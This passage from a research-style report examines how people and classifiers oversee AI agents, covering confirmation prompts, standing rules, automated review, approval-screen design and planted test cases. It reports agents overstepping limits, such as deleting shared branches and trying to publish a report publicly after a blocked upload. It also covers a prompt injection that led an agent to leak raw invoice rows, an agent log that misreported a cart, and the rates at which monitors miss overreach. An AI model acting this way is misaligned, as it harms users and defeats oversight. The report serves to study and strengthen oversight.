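| Changes something in the world | Buying the shoes, sending an email | The agent asks for confirmation |
| Takes place on a sensitive site | Working in the user's email | The agent pauses if the user stops watching |
| Too risky | Trading stocks | The agent refuses |

OpenAI first tried the model without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which the user could have reversed within minutes. The other 5 included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. Sorting actions by type can miss errors like the reminder. Most calendar entries are harmless, so a rule that treated them all as low risk would have let this one through without review.

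In a test with 607 tasks, OpenAI's agent, after training, asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it. OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. It didn't measure how well users respond to these requests, and the 90% figure seems to assume an almost perfect user. If the agent asks 92% of the time, the user has to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asks about to prevent 90% of all mistakes. A user who catches 60% would prevent about 55%.

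OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor, which had similar safeguards, requested approval in 91% of cases. For the most critical actions, it requested approval before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These figures are reassuring, but they describe behaviour the model learned in training, so a firm that wants a guarantee for payments would be wiser to have the payment software require approval.

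People also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a firm can't look up the right categories. It has to decide how much risk to accept, and someone with the authority to accept that risk should make the decision.

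### Approving a plan

A person can approve a plan for the whole task instead of each step. In the example with 200 actions, reading every request would take 100 minutes. If she spent ten minutes on the plan instead, she would save 90 minutes and could think about how the steps fit together.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but the rates don't prove it, because nobody knows how many of the plans were bad. If users rejected 39% of good plans and 39% of bad ones, their d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, would be zero. To compare the two fairly, researchers could plant the same harmful steps in some plans and among single actions, then measure how often users catch them in each case.

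Plans also leave out the details that can make a step harmful. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but a plan to "delete old branches" would have looked fine.

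Approving a plan is therefore better for catching a misunderstood goal than a bad step. Plan approval would be more useful if software compared each action with the approved plan and sent only departures to a person for review. If the clerk had approved a plan to match invoices and update phone numbers, the software would flag a change of bank details.

### Standing rules

Standing rules let people decide once, when they have time to think, instead of during other work. Yan tested whether this improves protection by having 113 participants supervise the same 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach. The participants included the 34 described earlier who approved every action.

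For a second group of 44 people, a model reviewed the actions first. It let 8 run and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. A third group of 35 first set a rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

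| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They saved little time, if any, because setting the rules took much of the time they gained from seeing fewer prompts. The saving would presumably grow over weeks of use.

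The rules gave little protection because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "allow" rules let 15 cases of overreach run automatically, but participants approved another 133 themselves when the assistant asked. Some had changed their minds, approving 24 of the 56 overreach actions that participants had said beforehand the assistant should never take on its own.

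Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. The rule on spending money covered both the airport ride that the user wanted and a lounge pass that she hadn't asked for, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both. Broad categories are only part of the explanation, though. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", even though both actions in that category were overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted. They couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

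It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so much more overreach when asked. The strictest participants may have chosen "never", which would have left the more lenient ones to answer the prompts. But that can't explain the lower total, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Setting rules may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the dangerous cases. Yan's experiment can't test this, and participants in all three groups reported a similar sense of control.

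The groups weren't entirely random either, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the others were complete. Among those assigned at random, the gap was 25 points, but only 16 of them were in the standing-rules group.

Yan's results also offer a small test of the capacity argument. The group with automated review saw the same seven cases of overreach with eight fewer harmless prompts, and blocked no more of those cases than the group that approved everything. This is weak evidence against the argument, since 18 prompts in about 11 minutes are too few to wear many people out. But it suggests that removing a few harmless prompts from a short session won't make people noticeably more careful.

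Narrower rules would probably work better than Yan's four categories. Yan suggests that after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the system could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new recipients. The accounts clerk's "always allow" for supplier records would have been much safer if it had covered only phone numbers. Similarly, when a user turns on automated review, Claude Code keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, but sets aside rules that would let almost any command skip the review.

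Rules in plain language also need software that can recognise which tools they cover. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories, although the experiment didn't use it. In a simulation of forbidding each category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the category and stopped 4% of those that didn't. A user who chooses "never" for deletions may reasonably think that deletions are impossible, but this program would still let some through.

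### How automated review works

In Claude Code, the two-stage classifier, the model that reviews actions, sees only some of what the agent does. Reading and searching go ahead without review, as do edits to files inside the project and anything that the user's narrower rules allow. Most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to websites, go to the classifier, which works in two stages:

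1. A fast filter answers only yes or no to whether it should block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter says yes, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through the case before it decides.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results of the agent's searches and commands, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. Without those results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up a job's number or guessed it, and neither could the user in the "cancel my job" incident.

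When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it stops and a person takes over. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do.

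OpenAI combines automated review with confinement. Codex can work inside its sandbox without approval and needs approval only to go beyond it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a separate agent can decide these requests instead of the user, without changing the sandbox or its limits. According to OpenAI, sessions then stop for a person about 200 times less often. The agent's approval rate, which OpenAI puts at around 99% of the requests it reviews, is as hard to interpret as a person's 97% rate.

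### How much automated review catches

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases where an agent went further than the user wanted.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| d′ | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The second stage reduces the number of harmless actions blocked but lets more overreach through. That trade-off is probably worthwhile when harm is rare. If 5 in 10,000 actions are harmful, the first stage alone would catch about 0.5 more harmful actions than both stages together, but would block roughly 810 more harmless ones.

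With both stages, the classifier has a d′ of 3.6, slightly higher than the 3.3 of the careful reviewer in the earlier example. The comparison is rough, because that reviewer is invented and the classifier's two rates come from different sets of actions. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, because it represents about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for the classifier to detect too.

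In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change), and the classifier could treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history on the shared server. The user knows whether she meant that, so these are good cases to put to a person. If the classifier triggered a prompt whenever an action was dangerous and the user's consent was doubtful, it might catch many of these cases, but users would get more prompts.

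In the experiment with 1,053 paid testers, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed (5%), so those commands seem to have been hard for people to catch too. Having people approve everything as well would have raised the total stopped to 943, or 89.6%, a gain of just over half a percentage point.

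Among the flagged real sessions described earlier, 2.4% of those with automated review contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random. It advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so users who follow this advice choose manual approval for the work in which serious harm is most likely.

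The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, though both modes are equally safe. This might happen if sessions with automated review run longer, giving the safety systems more to flag. The gap may still be real, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment with testers.

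Automated review blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer. Anthropic calls this evidence that the review is "doing real work", but false alarms could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session in which it reviews 26 of them has a 10% chance of at least one block.

Independent testing has also found that automated permission systems miss some actions they should stop, as Yan notes. Anthropic wrote in March that automated review is a big improvement for people who skip all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully.

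### Beyond coding

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. Automated review is also the default in the Cowork side panel of Anthropic's browser agent, which goes back to asking about each step if it is repeatedly blocked.

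The figures Anthropic published with the announcement cover only Claude Code and may not carry over to office work, where mistakes are often harder to undo. An accounts clerk can't unsend an email the way a developer can restore an earlier version of a file. The boundary between trusted and outside destinations is also less clear in office work. Claude Code's classifier initially trusts only the project the user is working in, so it treats sending data anywhere else as a potential risk. Office workers send data to outsiders all day, and a classifier that applied the same rule to every email would block a lot of ordinary work.

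Willison's call for independent confirmation mainly concerns attacks through hidden instructions. In an outside test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models under automated review. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran in bypass mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Willison doubts that any version of automated review could stop a harmful program disguised as an ordinary setup step. He would rather confine agents by denying them access to the data or tools that could do harm.

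### Sorting the clerk's forty requests

The accounts clerk gets forty requests a day, and one in 2,000 is harmful. Suppose every harmful request is a change of bank details, and the agent proposes one such change a day. If the firm asks her only about these changes, one prompt in fifty is harmful.

On the earlier figures, reading one of these prompts is worth 50 pence to the clerk and costs 12.5 pence of her time, so it is now in her own interest to read it. It is worth £20 to the firm, which could easily afford to have her phone the supplier as well, since a five-minute call costs £1.25. The other 39 requests could go ahead under standing rules or automated review, preferably with a record that lets the firm reverse them.

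This arrangement leaves a gap. A fraudster who knows that the clerk phones suppliers could first ask to change a supplier's phone number, which the agent would do without the clerk's approval. When the request to change the bank details arrived a week later, she would call the fraudster to check it. Changing a phone number is harmless unless the firm relies on that number to verify payments. To close the gap, the clerk would have to call a number that had been on file for some time, or the firm would have to start asking her about phone numbers again.

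## What should an approval request show?

Even a reviewer who gets only a few requests can approve a harmful one if the screen leaves out the fact that makes it harmful. In the earlier example, the user had told the agent to send an approved auditor only summary totals. Instructions that an attacker had hidden in a vendor's note led the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file, report.csv, before asking for approval to send it.

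Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. The user permitted each step, but together the steps do something she prohibited. By contrast, a reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, from the request alone. Displaying the recipient more prominently would help the reviewer catch the forbidden payment but not the problem with report.csv, because the auditor is the right recipient. A full log of the agent's steps would contain the evidence, but the reviewer would have to find and connect the relevant lines.

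### Four versions of the same request

Twenty of the 80 volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment used the conventional prompt described earlier. The other 60 used one of three interfaces that showed more:

- exact arguments, which added the precise details of the action, such as the file and the recipient
- a chronological log, which also included the user's original instruction and every earlier step in time order
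- a "Cumulative Consent Ledger", which contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around one statement of what the action would do

Together they made 960 decisions about email, documents and purchasing, half of them on harmful requests.

| | Plain prompt | Exact arguments | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
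| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

The rise in d′ shows that people with the ledger were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but they were also more willing to reject requests in general. If people with the plain prompt had kept their d′ of 1.26 but rejected harmless requests as often as the ledger's users did, they would have caught about 57% of the harmful requests instead of 45%. So about 12 points of the 31-point gain in the catch rate came from a greater willingness to reject, and about 19 from better judgement.

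Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last step, from the log to the ledger, only rearranged those facts and may not have helped people stop harmful actions. People approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's users approved 7.9 percentage points fewer, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The evidence that the ledger is faster than the log is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds and an interval that barely excludes zero. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

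Both the log and the ledger took at least twice as long as the plain prompt, and people found them much more demanding. In ten minutes, a reviewer could answer about 37 plain prompts or 18 with the ledger. If every request were equally likely to be harmful, she would stop about a fifth more harmful actions with the plain prompts than with the ledger, because she would answer twice as many requests. This comparison is rough, since it uses median times and assumes she never tires. But it suggests that a detailed screen is worth using only when the firm sends her few enough requests to read them all.

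### How the ledger works

The ledger's design follows four principles. The first is to restate the user's intent, so the screen begins with her instruction word for word. If she returns to review the request after an hour of other work, she doesn't have to remember that she asked for summary totals only.

The screen must also show the exact action. The ledger takes the tool, file and recipient from a recorder that tracks what the agent did, not from the agent's own description. The approval covers only those details, so if the agent changes the recipient after the reviewer approves, the software must check again.

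The third principle is to put the consequence into one statement. The reviewer reads directly above the buttons that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't include a verdict on whether this is a violation, so the reviewer has to compare it with her instruction and decide. Leaving out the verdict also kept the experiment fair, because the log didn't have one either.

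Every claim in an approval request must be easy to check. The request should link each claim to the steps that support it and show where evidence is missing, so that the reviewer doesn't take a gap in the records as a sign that nothing went wrong.

The ledger had no apparent advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, such as data that passes through a spreadsheet and a summary before it reaches the attachment. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too compressed for these cases and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. But 7 in 30 is close to the ledger's overall rate of harmful approvals, so its users did no worse on these requests than on others. With only 30 decisions per interface, each rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

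A bigger concern is that every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. In practice, software would have to work out which data the agent had used to build each file. Hossain and colleagues tested such a monitor separately, and it flagged 69 of 80 scripted cumulative violations. The ledger's users had rejected 58 of 80 cumulative violations, or 72.5%. If they rejected none of the violations the monitor missed, their catch rate would fall to about 63%, almost the same as the 64% for people who used the log.

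The monitor needed the user's instruction to work well. Without it, the monitor detected only 30 of the 80 cumulative violations, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A general warning that a file contains sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for quoting the user's request. When the monitor blocked actions itself, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 runs instead of 52, though slightly more legitimate work went unfinished. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software could decide the clear cases and send those with missing evidence to people.

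### Checking a finished task

People who review an agent's finished work also have to find the few details that matter. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent with its ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent didn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. In a pizza order, the agent's log listed three items when the cart held two, and the participant believed the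 log. Participants complained that the text was long and repetitive. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

The second study tested three shorter displays. Participants judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, or a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. They identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited sensible websites in a sensible order without showing that it copied the wrong price.

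In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the relevant text and screenshots and compared this version with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
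| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made 37 correct judgements out of 48 with the checklist, compared with 35 with the other display. The published averages imply that they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. The checklist didn't help people catch more errors. It probably helped them decide faster, but this is uncertain because the confidence interval for the time saved includes zero.

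The rise in confidence is worrying because someone who feels sure has less reason to keep looking. It may have arisen partly because the researchers built the checklist from the agent's own account, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the plain prompt. But the statements in their study were always correct, which could explain the difference. A test with some wrong statements would show whether the ledger also makes people too confident.

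The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping. In the first study, only two participants noticed that the agent had priced the aquarium tickets for someone from outside Washington state. An agent can't stop to ask about every assumption, but it can list the ones that affect the result. Participants praised these lists, and some used them to find errors.

### When explanations help

An approval request could also include the agent's reasons for the action. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations help when they make checking much easier. A reviewer can accept the machine's answer, do the task herself, or use the explanation to check the answer. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation saves her no effort, and she may as well accept the answer without checking.

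One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same information but worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them through the maze. In an exploratory test, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. This supports Herley's view that people weigh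 the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

An agent's written reason for changing a bank account rarely has a flaw as visible as a maze path that crosses a wall. "The supplier has provided updated details" would be just as plausible in a fraud as in a genuine change. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Fok and Weld, who think explanations seldom improve decisions because they don't help people verify the answer.

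Newer experiments with language models support this. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw three relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

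| What people could see | Time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 40% |

The estimates in the last column follow from the published acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 86%, 83% and 81%, because people who saw explanations also accepted nearly all the correct answers. On the same estimates, d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0 in all three groups, so the explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept answers without making them much worse at telling right from wrong. That shift would be expensive for an employer who loses far more from a missed fraud than from a delayed payment.

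The explanations weren't always misleading. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, but it sometimes gave reasons against a wrong answer instead, which presumably helped people catch some of the 40%. The paragraphs also had limits, since people who could read the whole article tended to be the most accurate on answers that summarised a longer stretch of text.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links to sources. Its 308 participants answered difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions with a model's help. People agreed with 78% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 83% when they also saw an explanation, and 68% when they saw links instead. With both, they agreed with 77%, so adding an explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the links.

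Even when shown only the links, people had little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since they agreed with 73% of correct answers. One reason may be that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both available passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. They could open the passages with a click inside the task, which is less work than finding the relevant line on another website. They may also have taken checking more seriously because it was their task.

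Some of the explanations in Kim and colleagues' study contained contradictions. One had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% when it was consistent. As with the path through the wall, people could spot the error without outside knowledge.

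### One request, rewritten

The fraudster's request to the accounts clerk shows how a designer could apply these findings. The details below are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Update supplier record? | Change the bank account of Hartley Packaging? |
| Your instruction | Not shown | "Match this week's invoices and update suppliers' contact details." |
| Change | Supplier 4471, one field | From account ending 2207 (31 payments since 2021) to account ending 9154 (no payments) |
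| Effect | Not shown | Friday's payment of £2,000 and all later payments will go to the new account. |
| Source | "The supplier has provided updated details." | Invoice 883, emailed from an address that is not on file. The invoice opens beside this request. |
| Not confirmed | Not shown | Nobody has confirmed the change by phone. The supplier's phone number changed seven days ago. Earlier number: 0113 496 0142. |
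| Buttons | Continue, Always allow, Decline | Change bank account, Hold until I have called, Reject |

The new version has about 90 words, which the clerk could read in under 25 seconds. The rules behind it would also work for other requests:

- Quote the instruction. The clerk asked for contact details, so she can see that a change of bank account goes further.
- Show the old and new values together, and take them from the firm's records instead of the agent's description.
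- State the effect on the world. A command or the name of a database field leaves the reviewer to work it out, as did many of the prompts in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.
- Replace the agent's reasons with evidence that could prove it wrong, and put the most important fact on the screen itself.
- List what the agent assumed and what nobody has checked.
- Offer a useful alternative to yes and no. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study asked for one when the agent stopped for approval.

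The screen should also show facts that differ between harmful and harmless requests. Every genuine change of bank account involves a new account with no past payments, so the clerk would soon stop noticing that line. An unfamiliar email address and a recent change of phone number are rarer in genuine requests, so they are better signs of fraud. If the screen also shows the earlier phone number, she can call that one and avoid reaching the fraudster.

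Nobody has tested this rewrite, and it depends on records that the agent's software may not be able to access. If the software can't determine when the phone number last changed, the request should show that the date is unknown, because leaving the line out would suggest that the number was safe to call.

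## How can reviewers be kept attentive and competent?

The accounts clerk can click "Change bank account" on the rewritten request as quickly as she clicked "Continue" on the old one. Her employer can try to improve her reviewing by making her think before she accepts, planting fake cases, limiting her workload or keeping her in practice. Fake cases look the most promising, because they can help reviewers catch more errors and show the employer whether they are reading the requests. All these measures take time, so they make sense only for a small share of an agent's actions.

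### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they can't accept advice automatically. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people online. Participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but in a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

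In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once. Three forcing designs held it back:

- participants had to click a button to see it
- participants answered on their own first and could then change their answer
- participants waited 30 seconds for it

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
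| Right ingredient over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time when a correct suggestion appeared immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing, so they probably rejected some good advice too. If both effects are real and stay constant, forcing lowers overall accuracy when the AI is wrong in less than about a fifth of cases. It would still be worthwhile where a missed error does far more harm than a rejected correct answer.

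Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) and liked them slightly less, though the difference in liking could be due to chance. Across the designs, people tended to do better on the AI's errors when they liked the system less. The paid task took only fifteen minutes, and an employee who faces the same obstacle every day might mind it more.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't. On the full task, including the substitute, people who enjoy it went from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong, and people who don't went from 3% to 6%. The difference between those gains is small enough to be due to chance, and both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient. *AI Watchdog* (2026) gives more reason for concern. It describes an experiment in which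 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort. In another experiment it describes, showing people only part of an AI's solution protected them from wrong answers less well than showing all of it.

The 30-second wait did about as well as the other two forcing designs, but slowing people's responses did not fix the problem of missed rare targets in visual search. The difference may be that Buçinca's participants waited before they saw the suggestion, so they could use the time to form their own answer. A countdown on an Approve button doesn't give reviewers that chance, because the proposed action is already on the screen.

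### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

When a reviewer answers before seeing the AI's output, the employer gets a record of her own judgment, a benefit that accuracy figures leave out. Over many cases, this record shows how good she is without help, how often the AI's output changes her mind, and whether those changes are improvements. Answering first also gives her practice at the work.

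People may stick to an answer once they have given it, though. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system that scores teaching videos. The experts revised 17% of their own ratings where the AI was right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error in its output. Whether the AI was right therefore made little difference to how often they revised their ratings.

The main drawback of having reviewers judge every case before seeing the AI's output is that the AI saves them no time. A manager reviewing job applications could instead score a random tenth of them before looking at the AI's scores. She would still collect useful records, but the other nine tenths would get no protection.

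A clerk can't judge an action before she knows what it is, so most confirmation prompts can't collect her view before showing her what the agent proposes. She could still supply an independent fact. For a change of bank details, the software could hide the new account number, have her phone the supplier and type the last four digits she hears, and then compare them with the agent's. The check would be useless if she copied the digits from a fraudulent invoice, because they would match.

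### Warnings that change appearance

In the app-store experiment described earlier, varying a warning's appearance prevented about two thirds of the decline in refusals over three weeks. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) reports the brain-imaging part of this research, in which warnings that varied in appearance kept their advantage over static ones throughout a five-day experiment. But office workers use the same software for years, and over that time they may get used to the variation too.

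Anthony Vance, who led the research, says the variations have to attract attention without annoying people, according to Campus Technology's *Research* (2018). Changing the layout of an approval request also slows checking, because a clerk can check the account number faster when they know where to find it. A designer could vary the frame and keep the facts in the same place, but that might weaken the effect, since small visual changes did little in the cookie-banner experiments.

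### Planted test cases

Airports test baggage screeners on the job with software called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reacts within a set time, she sees a message that it was a test. Otherwise, she sees a message that she missed it. Under EU rules, many airports require screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum to take extra training and pass an exam before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

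Planted cases can make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays containing a T and told the students afterwards where it was. In a later experiment with two possible targets and 32 students, planted cases raised the catch rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. False alarms did not increase in either experiment.

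The benefit did not spread to other kinds of target. When every planted case contained a T, students got no better at finding a rare O. Eye tracking may explain this, as planted cases drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them search more of the display. A clerk whose employer plants only fake changes of bank details may therefore get good at spotting those but no better at noticing a suspicious new phone number.

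These 32 students also saw far more tests than an employer could use. They got one planted display for every three real ones, which for the clerk would mean about thirteen fake requests a day. Airports in the studies below used one for every thirty or fifty bags. The same research suggests that planted cases work by making targets seem more common, so planting fewer would probably have a smaller effect.

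Even a small number of tests could change the clerk's incentives. Earlier, only one request in 2,000 was harmful, so she would have had to lose £500 for each one she missed to make reading prompts worth her time. Suppose that one request in fifty is now a test, and that missing it means 50 minutes of tedious training. At £15 an hour, that costs her £12.50, which is enough for her to break even on the same assumptions. The firm no longer needs to threaten her with such a large penalty, and the tests take less than half a minute a day.

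### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a reviewer catches 80% of harmful requests or only 50%. If her true catch rate is *q*, her chance of catching exactly *k* of *n* planted requests is:

P(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*)

The employer chooses a pass mark and adds up the chances of every score at or above it.

| Planted requests | Pass mark | A 50% reviewer passes | An 80% reviewer fails |
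|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 32% |
| 18 | 13 | 4.8% | 13% |
| 28 | 19 | 4.4% | 3.9% |

A test with ten cases would fail a third of the good reviewers. Eighteen cases are a reasonable minimum, and 28 keep the chances of failing a good reviewer and passing a poor one both below 5%. Comparing two reviewers takes more cases because both scores are uncertain. The employer would need to give each reviewer about 39 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between scores of 50% and 80%.

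If the clerk reviews forty requests a day and one in fifty is a planted test, she would see 18 tests in about 23 working days and 28 in 35. If the firm asks her only about bank details, she would get just one real request a day. The firm could then plant perhaps one test a week, and 18 tests would take more than four months. It could get an answer sooner by pooling several clerks' results, but it would learn only how well they do as a group.

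The calculation assumes that all planted cases are equally hard, but real ones aren't. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared each screener's scores on even days with those on odd days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. Nearly everyone caught nearly all the images, so the differences between screeners were mostly noise. For 74 checked-baggage screeners, who were shown harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. An employer that wants to compare reviewers therefore needs test cases that some of them will miss.

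How to interpret a catch rate also depends on how difficult the cases are. Experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct outputs, a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A firm could get almost any catch rate by choosing easier or harder errors, so a score of 90% is impressive only if the planted cases resemble real fraud.

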